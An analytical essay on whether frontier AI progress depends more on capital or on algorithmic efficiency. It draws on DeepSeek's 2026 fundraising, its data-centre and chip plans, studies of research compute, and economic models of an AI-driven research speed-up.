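DeepSeek passes much of this saving on to its customers, so it earns very little per token. V4-Flash's output costs 28 cents per million tokens. Even if DeepSeek charged that much for every token, it would have to sell about 3.6 quadrillion of them to take in $1 billion. At its July 2026 rate, OpenRouter would need more than a year to handle that many across all its models. At these prices, DeepSeek's efficiency does not generate the money for a large data centre.

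### Two rounds in one year

DeepSeek closed its first round in June 2026. People familiar with the deal put its size at about 51 billion yuan, or $7.5 billion, according to 金融界's *消息称DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026). Liang reportedly supplied about 20 billion yuan, the internet company Tencent 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and an affiliated fund 5 billion. Outsiders therefore put in about 31 billion yuan.

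The second round was twice as large. In October, The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* put it at nearly $16 billion, based on details the outlet had obtained. A Chinese summary of that report, DoNews' *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), gives the amount as 105.5 billion yuan. State-owned investors supplied about 27 percent of the second round, compared with 2 percent of the first.

DeepSeek has not disclosed how much it raised, but company records updated in November confirm that the funding round took place. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that the records show the new investors' joint vehicle holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, and puts the company's value after the round at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion).

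The records are also consistent with the reported amount of 105.5 billion yuan. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by about 21.1 percent, according to the National Business Daily's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026). In September, 智通财经's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO* (2026) had put the company's value before the round at 500 billion yuan. If the new investors bought their shares at that valuation, they paid 21.1 percent of it, or 105.5 billion yuan. Tencent and funds backed by CATL each supplied about 9.6 percent of the round, which fits the 10 billion yuan that each reportedly invested. The vehicle's registered contributions come to only 3.4 billion yuan, but that may be a formal amount and not the full price of the shares.

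Reports that DeepSeek plans to go public rely on unnamed sources. Reuters reported that the company was preparing for a possible listing. According to 智通财经, DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, and wanted to start the process in 2026.

According to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), Liang told investors that he hoped to spend the money within half a year if possible, though the transcript of his remarks is unconfirmed. If he meant the first round, that is about $15 billion a year. SemiAnalysis's January 2025 estimate implied that DeepSeek's computing cost about $640 million a year. The figures are only loosely comparable, because much of the new spending would be on hardware that lasts for years, but DeepSeek was clearly planning to operate on a much larger scale.

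### A gigawatt in Inner Mongolia

The largest known use for the money is a data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026) relayed a July 2026 Bloomberg report that DeepSeek planned to add a gigawatt of capacity there, partly in its own buildings and partly in leased ones, and hoped to have some of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the plan. DeepSeek did not comment, but one of its job advertisements mentioned building a gigawatt-scale campus.

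A one-gigawatt data centre would draw more than 300 times as much power as DeepSeek's old A100 cluster. It would be larger than any data centre a Chinese company was then operating, though American companies were planning sites of 3 and 5 gigawatts. Electricity in Ulanqab can cost as little as 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, according to 虎嗅网. At that price, a full gigawatt of power all year would cost about 3 billion yuan, or roughly $450 million. That is more than 20 times the estimated cost of pre-training both V4 models.

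DeepSeek reportedly wants the site mainly to serve users, at least at first. TechNode (2026), again relaying Bloomberg, reported that DeepSeek planned to order at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, which would fill only part of the site. The company intended to use them to answer users' requests and had no current plans to train models on them. DeepSeek has not confirmed the order, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

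### Chips that money cannot easily buy

A sum of $23 billion would buy more than 750,000 advanced Nvidia chips at $30,000 each. That is almost 40 times the computing power Liang reportedly told investors DeepSeek had. But US export controls prevent DeepSeek from buying these chips freely.

One alternative is Huawei. DeepSeek spent months working with Huawei and another Chinese chip designer to rewrite parts of V4's code, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. The same report said that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's next chips. DeepSeek therefore has to compete with much richer companies for these chips, and how soon it can fill its data centre depends on how many Huawei can make.

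Smuggling may be another source. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek had used banned Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, to develop an upcoming model. Its unnamed sources said the chips were installed in data centres abroad for inspection, then dismantled and shipped to China, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). That fits Liang's reported remark about noncompliant chips, but neither account is confirmed.

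Some of the money DeepSeek raised may reflect American export controls rather than the cost of AI progress itself. The controls create a chip shortage that DeepSeek can't overcome with capital alone, but they can also increase the capital it needs. DoNews gave the rising price of Nvidia's best chips as one of two reasons DeepSeek doubled its target for the second round. If a shortage doubles the price of a chip, a developer needs twice as much capital for the same computing power, even though training a model takes no more operations than before.

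### Kimi K3 and the other Chinese laboratories

Moonshot's experience is better evidence for the capital-barrier argument. Its Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, got close to the frontier partly because Moonshot had returned to larger-scale pre-training. According to 虎嗅网, K3's developers wrote in their technical report that quick gains from letting models reason for longer had hidden a lack of pre-training, which was an important reason for the widening gap with the frontier.

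Other labs are putting more computing into different stages of training. Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 but expanded reinforcement learning. ByteDance reportedly wants to build models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

Serving these models is a problem too, as Moonshot's pause in new K3 subscriptions showed. K3 was also slow, at 33 tokens a second. That was less than half the speed of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to figures compiled by Taboga, although K3's size could partly explain this. DeepSeek's researchers had run into similar shortages when they tested V4 that spring. They left some results blank for Moonshot's K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 because the services were too busy to respond. Among American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also failed to respond to many of their requests.

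None of these Chinese laboratories earns enough to pay for such growth. 虎嗅网 estimated in August 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu together had annualised revenue of slightly more than $2 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic had more than $100 billion. The Chinese figure relies partly on market rumours, and the American one may be too high, because Axios reported in October that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion lower than earlier reports had suggested. Even if the American total were $80 billion, it would still be about 40 times the Chinese total.

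Investors are also funding other Chinese AI developers. Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion in 2026, and Zhipu, which had already listed in Hong Kong, wanted to raise another 15 billion yuan by listing in mainland China. Larger companies can spend far more. Tencent and Alibaba together spent about 120 billion yuan on AI capital expenditure in a single quarter, more than DeepSeek raised in its whole second round. According to 虎嗅网, Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the same week that DeepSeek's new investors appeared in the company records.

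### Do Chinese models cost a tenth as much to train?

In the TechNode article *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, Li (2026) cites an estimate by the bank UBS that leading Chinese models may cost roughly a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones. If so, Chinese companies should need far less capital to stay near the frontier. But Li shows no calculation behind the estimate, names no models and does not specify whether it covers only final training runs or all of development.

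Li attributes the gap partly to mixture-of-experts designs. Some Chinese models use at most about 10 percent of their parameters for each task, compared with an estimated 15 to 30 percent for some American ones. V4-Pro fits this pattern, using about 3 percent. But the cost of a training run depends on the number of active parameters, not their share of the total, and American companies rarely publish either figure for their best models. Li also writes that leading Chinese providers keep their chips busier, but that applies to serving models, not training them.

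A tenfold difference in run costs is believable, since V3's run cost between a quarter and a thirtieth as much as the American runs it was compared with. Some of the difference would come from training later. If V4-Pro was three to six months behind, the delay alone would make it 1.4 to 2 times cheaper if costs fall fourfold a year, or 1.8 to 3.2 times cheaper if they fall tenfold. Better methods would have to account for the rest, unless the foreign models were larger or more capable than "comparable" suggests.

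Low spending can also be a sign of scarcity. A laboratory that cannot get more chips has to train smaller models, and its low costs will look like efficiency. Li says computing capacity is the main constraint on Chinese companies, because they need enough of it to turn demand into revenue.

### What the money is for

Larger training runs cannot explain most of the $23 billion unless DeepSeek plans a sudden jump in scale, and experiments cannot explain most of it either. If final runs make up the same share of research computing at DeepSeek as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, $20 million of pre-training implies $90 million to $200 million of research computing. Doubling that to allow for V4's difficulties still gives less than 2 percent of the $23 billion.

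DeepSeek could still train much larger models, though. 虎嗅网 writes that DeepSeek believes larger models will keep getting better, and K3 gave it a reason to try. If DeepSeek spends billions on much larger runs and the experiments leading up to them, its fundraising will strongly support the capital-barrier argument. So far there is little public evidence of such spending.

Serving users is a better explanation for spending on this scale. It fits the reported order for 160,000 Huawei chips and Moonshot's trouble with subscriptions. But this spending grows with the number of customers, who pay for what they use. Li puts Chinese providers' gross margins on access to their models at 20 to 40 percent. A company that builds data centres to meet demand needs a lot of capital upfront, but this doesn't prove that each new generation of models must cost several times more than the last. It supports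 the capital-barrier argument indirectly, because developers need revenue to pay for later models and cannot earn it without enough chips to serve their customers.

Staff pay probably affects DeepSeek's prospects more than its budget. ByteDance, Xiaomi and other rivals had hired away some of its researchers, and in September DeepSeek announced it would add 150 people to a staff of about 300, according to 智通财经. If all 450 earned the $1.3 million the company has reportedly offered its most promising candidates, the wage bill would be about $585 million a year, or 2.5 percent of what it raised. Selling shares to outsiders also sets a price for any shares DeepSeek gives its staff, which could help it match rivals' offers.

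DeepSeek may also have raised so much because it could, in which case the amount is a poor measure of how much it needed. It first sought 50 billion yuan in the second round, then raised the target to about 100 billion because so many investors wanted to take part, Yicai Global reported. Going by the August figures, investors valued DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu at about $188 billion in total, or roughly 90 times their annualised revenue. Liang gave up little control, since he still held 75.31 percent of DeepSeek after both rounds, according to 虎嗅网. It also argued that the company was far from needing a stock listing to continue its research.

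But the other reason DoNews gave for doubling the target was to guard against an AI bubble. DeepSeek apparently expected to need money when investors might no longer offer it. A developer that believed efficiency had removed its need for capital would have had less reason to worry about losing access to investors.

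## Does progress at the frontier depend on capital or on efficiency?

Progress depends on both, because efficiency multiplies what a given budget can buy. V3 showed that a model near the frontier can be cheap to train some months after the first models of its kind, but not that the next, more capable model would be cheap. The leading American developers have roughly tripled or quadrupled their spending on computing every year since V3. It is harder to say whether efficiency could rise quickly without more money, which would have to happen for an intelligence explosion to proceed faster than its funding grew.

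### The capital-barrier argument, premise by premise

The argument runs as follows:

1. Each frontier generation costs several times more than the last.
2. The money has to come from revenue, or from investors who expect revenue later.
3. Revenue and investors' confidence can grow only so fast.
4. Finance therefore sets the pace of new generations, and of any intelligence explosion that needs several of them.

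DeepSeek's low costs are mainly relevant to the claim that each generation of models costs more than the last. Apart from a few days of falling stock prices, V3 provided little evidence about how fast AI companies' revenue can grow or how much lenders will risk on them. Even the evidence about costs is limited, because the claim is about the first model to reach a new level of capability, and other models had already passed V3's level.

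Three things determine how much effective compute a developer has:

effective compute = spending × computing per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Both capital and efficiency have been growing. Cottier and colleagues found that spending on a frontier training run rose 2.4-fold a year. AI chips have become about 1.3 times as cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If algorithmic efficiency also rises fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, the three trends together increase effective compute about 12.5-fold a year. With flat spending, it would still grow 5.2-fold a year.

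Suppose that a new generation needs 100 times the effective compute of the last. The table shows how long developers would wait for it.

| Yearly rise in algorithmic efficiency | If spending rises 2.4-fold a year | If spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 27 months | 47 months |
| 4-fold | 22 months | 34 months |
| 10-fold | 16 months | 22 months |

The factor of 100 is only an illustration, but the pattern holds for any factor. Without growth in spending, each generation takes between a third and three-quarters longer, which is a serious delay but far from a halt. Progress would depend more on capital only if better algorithms also required bigger budgets, a possibility excluded from the table.

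### How one gain helps both leaders and followers

More than a year before V3 came out, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explained why cheaper training need not erode the leaders' advantage. They treat a model's performance, p, as the result of two conversions. An investment of i dollars buys a number of operations, f_h(i), and the training algorithm turns those operations into performance:

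p = f_a(f_h(i))

Better chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a, and either improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model, which helps the richest developers too.

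Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual who all want some new capability. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the company and finally the individual. By that time the large investor has moved on to capabilities that the others can't afford.

Efficiency gains that every developer can use do not close the gap between large and small developers. If one developer spends $10 million on training and another spends $1 billion, a method that makes both four times as efficient gives them as much effective compute as $40 million and $4 billion bought before. The larger developer still has 100 times as much. If efficiency rises fourfold every year and neither developer spends more, the smaller one needs 3.3 years to match the effective compute the larger one started with.

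By the same arithmetic, a developer with far fewer resources can be only a few months behind the leaders. By Amodei's estimate, V3 trailed American models by seven to ten months. If efficiency rises fourfold a year, that lag cuts a follower's costs by a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2. But the leaders were also raising their budgets and buying better chips during those months. If their effective compute was growing 12.5-fold a year, a follower with that lag had between an eighth and a quarter as much as they did.

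Pilz and colleagues' model is conceptual, and they discuss several ways reality departs from it. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep many of their methods secret, which widens their lead. Open-weight releases such as DeepSeek's narrow it, because they let people use models they could not have trained themselves. The leaders' advantage also shrinks where better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further investment has brought almost no benefit. But where AI systems compete directly, as in stock trading, even a tiny lead can be very valuable.

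### How much computing does a new method need?

If researchers can find better methods with only a few chips, efficiency can rise without much capital. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to measure how much computing power such discoveries require. Barnett listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to pre-train Llama 3, V3 and their predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the number of operations in the experiments of the paper that introduced it, and the speed of the hardware used.

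Some of the most important ideas were cheap to test. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. At V3's cost per operation, that computation would cost about $65. The experiments for FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention released in 2022, would cost about $1,000.

A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computing operations, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some still required a lot of hardware. Testing Microsoft's ZeRO, which spreads a model's training over many chips, took a cluster with the power of about 50 H100s.

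Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under a strict limit on computing. They could have developed about half with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half with only eight H100 chips, which together cost roughly $240,000. Barnett concluded that restricting computing alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls were unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

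However, among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount needed grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). That is much faster than chips are getting cheaper, so the cost of a typical set of experiments has roughly doubled each year. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $1.6 million at V3's cost per operation. The median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, which would cost around $30 million to buy. Well-funded start-ups could afford that, but few university groups could.

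These figures understate what innovation costs. They cover only the experiments in the paper that first described each method, and omit failed ideas, earlier work, later tests on large models and anything closed laboratories keep secret. They also give a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research computing other than final training runs. That spending would be hard to explain if finding good methods usually cost as little as the published experiments.

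On the other hand, researchers with plenty of computing don't try hard to save it. Barnett notes that they could have run smaller experiments or stopped unpromising ones earlier, so they may have used more computing than they needed.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

A method can be cheap to discover but expensive to exploit. Gundlach and colleagues found this when they compared transformers with LSTMs, the older type of network that transformers replaced. They trained models of both kinds with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to larger models, they estimated that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets and 352-fold at 2023 budgets.

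Most of the other improvements they tested helped by about the same factor at every model size. The benefits also overlapped: multiplying the separate savings, including the one from switching to the transformer, predicted a 22-fold saving for small models, but models that combined all the improvements achieved only an 8-fold saving.

How much a developer gains from a decade of algorithmic research depends heavily on its training budget. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms made training about 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023 for a model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget in 2023. For a tiny model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain may have been only 20-fold, less than the roughly 32-fold improvement that chips alone provide in a decade if their performance doubles every two years.

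Rich and poor developers may not benefit equally from a new method, because some methods help more at larger scale. Suppose a method multiplies the effective compute of a developer with $1 billion by four, but that of a developer with $10 million by only two. The gap in their effective compute then grows from a factor of 100 to a factor of 200. A developer may also overlook such a method because it looks unimpressive in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a shortage of computing could slow both the discovery of better algorithms and the benefits from them.

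DeepSeek was not a small developer in this sense. V3's pre-training took about 250 times as many operations as the 2023 compute budget in their estimate, so DeepSeek could benefit fully from methods that work best at large scale. V3 is therefore much stronger evidence of what a well-equipped laboratory can do with a modest budget than of what a laboratory with a hundredth of DeepSeek's chips could do.

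The study stops at 2023, does not cover reasoning models, and includes no experiments on better training data. The researchers acknowledge that few people have worked on scaling up LSTMs, so better settings might have improved the LSTMs' results.

There is also a deeper objection, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raise in an appendix. They first describe an extreme case in which capability, C, depends on algorithms, A, and training compute, T, like this:

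C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms may raise AI capability only up to a limit, after which further gains require buying more computing power. If so, even brilliant automated researchers will soon have to wait for data centres.

But Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected their budgets to keep growing. If budgets had stopped growing, researchers would have had more reason to look for methods suited to small models. Past data cannot easily separate the two explanations, because budgets grew throughout. DeepSeek's history gives the objection some support. Its engineers had fewer chips than their American rivals, with slow links between them, and they developed DualPipe and compressed attention, though they still had thousands of chips for testing these methods.

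### What the leaders are spending

The leading developers have not let their budgets level off, which one would expect them to do if efficiency were replacing capital. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The 2026 commitment is more than twice what DeepSeek raised in its two funding rounds. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

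These budgets buy large numbers of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Anthropic had about 1.19 million by then. If DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 H100s in May 2026, OpenAI had almost 90 times as many five months earlier. Liang reportedly described only a tenfold lead to investors, so either the leaked transcript is wrong or he was counting something narrower, such as chips for training.

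Only part of this money goes into making better models. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training, and the rest to serve roughly a billion users. But at that share, $50 billion would still include $25 billion for research and training, five times what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

The developers who know most about the latest methods could have used them to save money, but they have bought more computing power instead. This suggests that progress needs large budgets, but does not prove it, because companies might be overspending for fear of falling behind.

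### Can revenue and investors keep up?

AI revenue has grown much faster than the capital-barrier argument might suggest. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Over those years, revenue grew faster than the cost of a frontier training run, which rose 2.4-fold a year.

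That growth came partly from better models. Sales accelerated after coding agents became good enough for demanding work at the end of 2025. Developers can therefore increase their revenue by improving their models, and that revenue pays for more computing and further improvements.

The pace cannot last indefinitely. You and Bye calculate that if frontier AI revenue kept tripling, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. They do not expect this, but the calculation shows that growth must either slow or transform the economy. Growth shows some signs of slowing. The two companies' revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, then took about four months to double again. Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion and had hardly changed in two months.

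Investors have so far been willing to supply a lot of money before revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined a $50 billion building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Lenders provided or committed almost all of it. About $34.5 billion was for Google's AI chips (TPUs) and $15.2 billion was for five data centres.

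To finance the chips, a company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, lenders can recover money by selling the chips, and Broadcom, which helps make them, has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charged 5.75 percent on the largest part of the Broadcom-backed debt and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without that backing, so some investors were willing to take more of the risk that Anthropic stops paying in return for higher interest.

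Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. But this is a single case, and most of the lenders were relying on guarantees from Broadcom or Google as well as on Anthropic itself. Such guarantees are available only as long as a few very rich suppliers are willing and able to give them.

The shortage in 2026 seems to have been of chips and data centres. The price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30 percent in the first months of the year. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported that even record spending was not buying enough computing power to meet demand. When supply is that tight, part of any extra spending only raises prices.

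Financing could limit growth much more towards the end of the decade. OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing capacity in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, so they could grow faster than the industry by taking over capacity from others. Epoch AI calculates that if their computing quadruples each year while the world's total triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry adds capacity.

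To keep quadrupling its computing at that point, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Three doublings would bring annual spending to $8 trillion, or nearly 8 percent of the world's current output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI itself makes the economy grow much faster. The argument that capital is a barrier may therefore have been premature in 2025 but may still turn out to be right.

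### What Google credited for Gemini 4

Google DeepMind's October safety report on a new model, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), provides rare evidence about what drives progress inside a leading laboratory. According to Decrypt, DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Argon scored above the company's long-term trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

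*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Financial Times interview from the end of November in which DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Google had released four of them in five weeks, starting with Argon.

The report deserves more weight on this point because it compared progress with an internal index, while Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement. But both accounts could be accurate. If improvements are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need much more help from AI just to keep up its usual pace. AI's contribution may also have been larger for the three models that followed Argon. In either case, DeepMind attributed its best-documented jump mostly to resources.

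### Could an intelligence explosion outrun its funding?

Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to test whether AI research could speed itself up on a fixed stock of chips. They call such a speedup a self-sustaining acceleration. It is less extreme than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities becoming infinite in finite time. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks.

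A 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's capability by about 0.065 points. The better model makes AI researchers more productive, which raises efficiency again. By the paper's estimates, 1 percent more research effort eventually yields about 1 percent more efficiency. This loop therefore sustains itself only if 0.065 points of capability make research at least 1 percent more productive, or about 15 percent per point. Below that, each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the acceleration fades.

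The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and probably gave engineers little benefit. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9 percent per point, compounded over the 16 points. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make them more than nine times as productive.

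This is less reassuring than it sounds, because it depends on the paper's assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If efficiency instead rises tenfold each year, which was Anson Ho's best guess, the return on research is about twice as high and the threshold falls to between 7 and 8 percent per point, below the estimate of 9 percent. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, and coding is only part of research. They also expect the effect of each point to grow as models improve.

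Their fuller model adds the financial loop, in which better AI earns money that buys more chips, so capital can speed up an explosion as well as hold it back. They expect this loop to be slower than the software loop because selling a product and building a data centre take time.

People who expect an intelligence explosion can fairly point to DeepSeek as a sign of how much software improvements can achieve. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues from V3's short training run that models could keep improving even if computing supply stopped growing. R1 is an even better example, because a new training method produced a large gain in reasoning for $294,000. If automated researchers found such methods ten times as fast as people do, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would take four months, compared with 3.3 years at the fourfold yearly rate. Growth in spending and better chips would add only a factor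 of about 1.5 in those four months, so funding would hardly matter.

Sceptics can reply that DeepSeek is no evidence of such a speed-up. V3 was roughly in line with the existing fall in costs, which human researchers had produced at their usual pace, and an explosion requires a pace many times faster. Automated researchers would also need chips for their experiments, and some experiments take a long time. V3's final run lasted almost two months, so a laboratory could fit only two runs of that length into the four months. Nobody yet knows how much adding researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure this and describe it as inconclusive.

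Automated researchers also run on chips, so a company with more chips can run more of them. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Amodei expected AI progress to be both very rapid and expensive. In the same essay in which he called V3 an ordinary step in a long decline in costs, he predicted that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, according to the extracts in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

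A real explosion would also make it much harder to catch up as DeepSeek did. Epoch AI notes that the leaders could use their extra computing to run more automated researchers and pull further ahead, even if their share of the world's chips stayed the same. At today's assumed pace, a developer whose methods are seven months out of date is 2.2 times less efficient than the leaders. If research ran ten times as fast, the same lag would make it more than 3,000 times less efficient.
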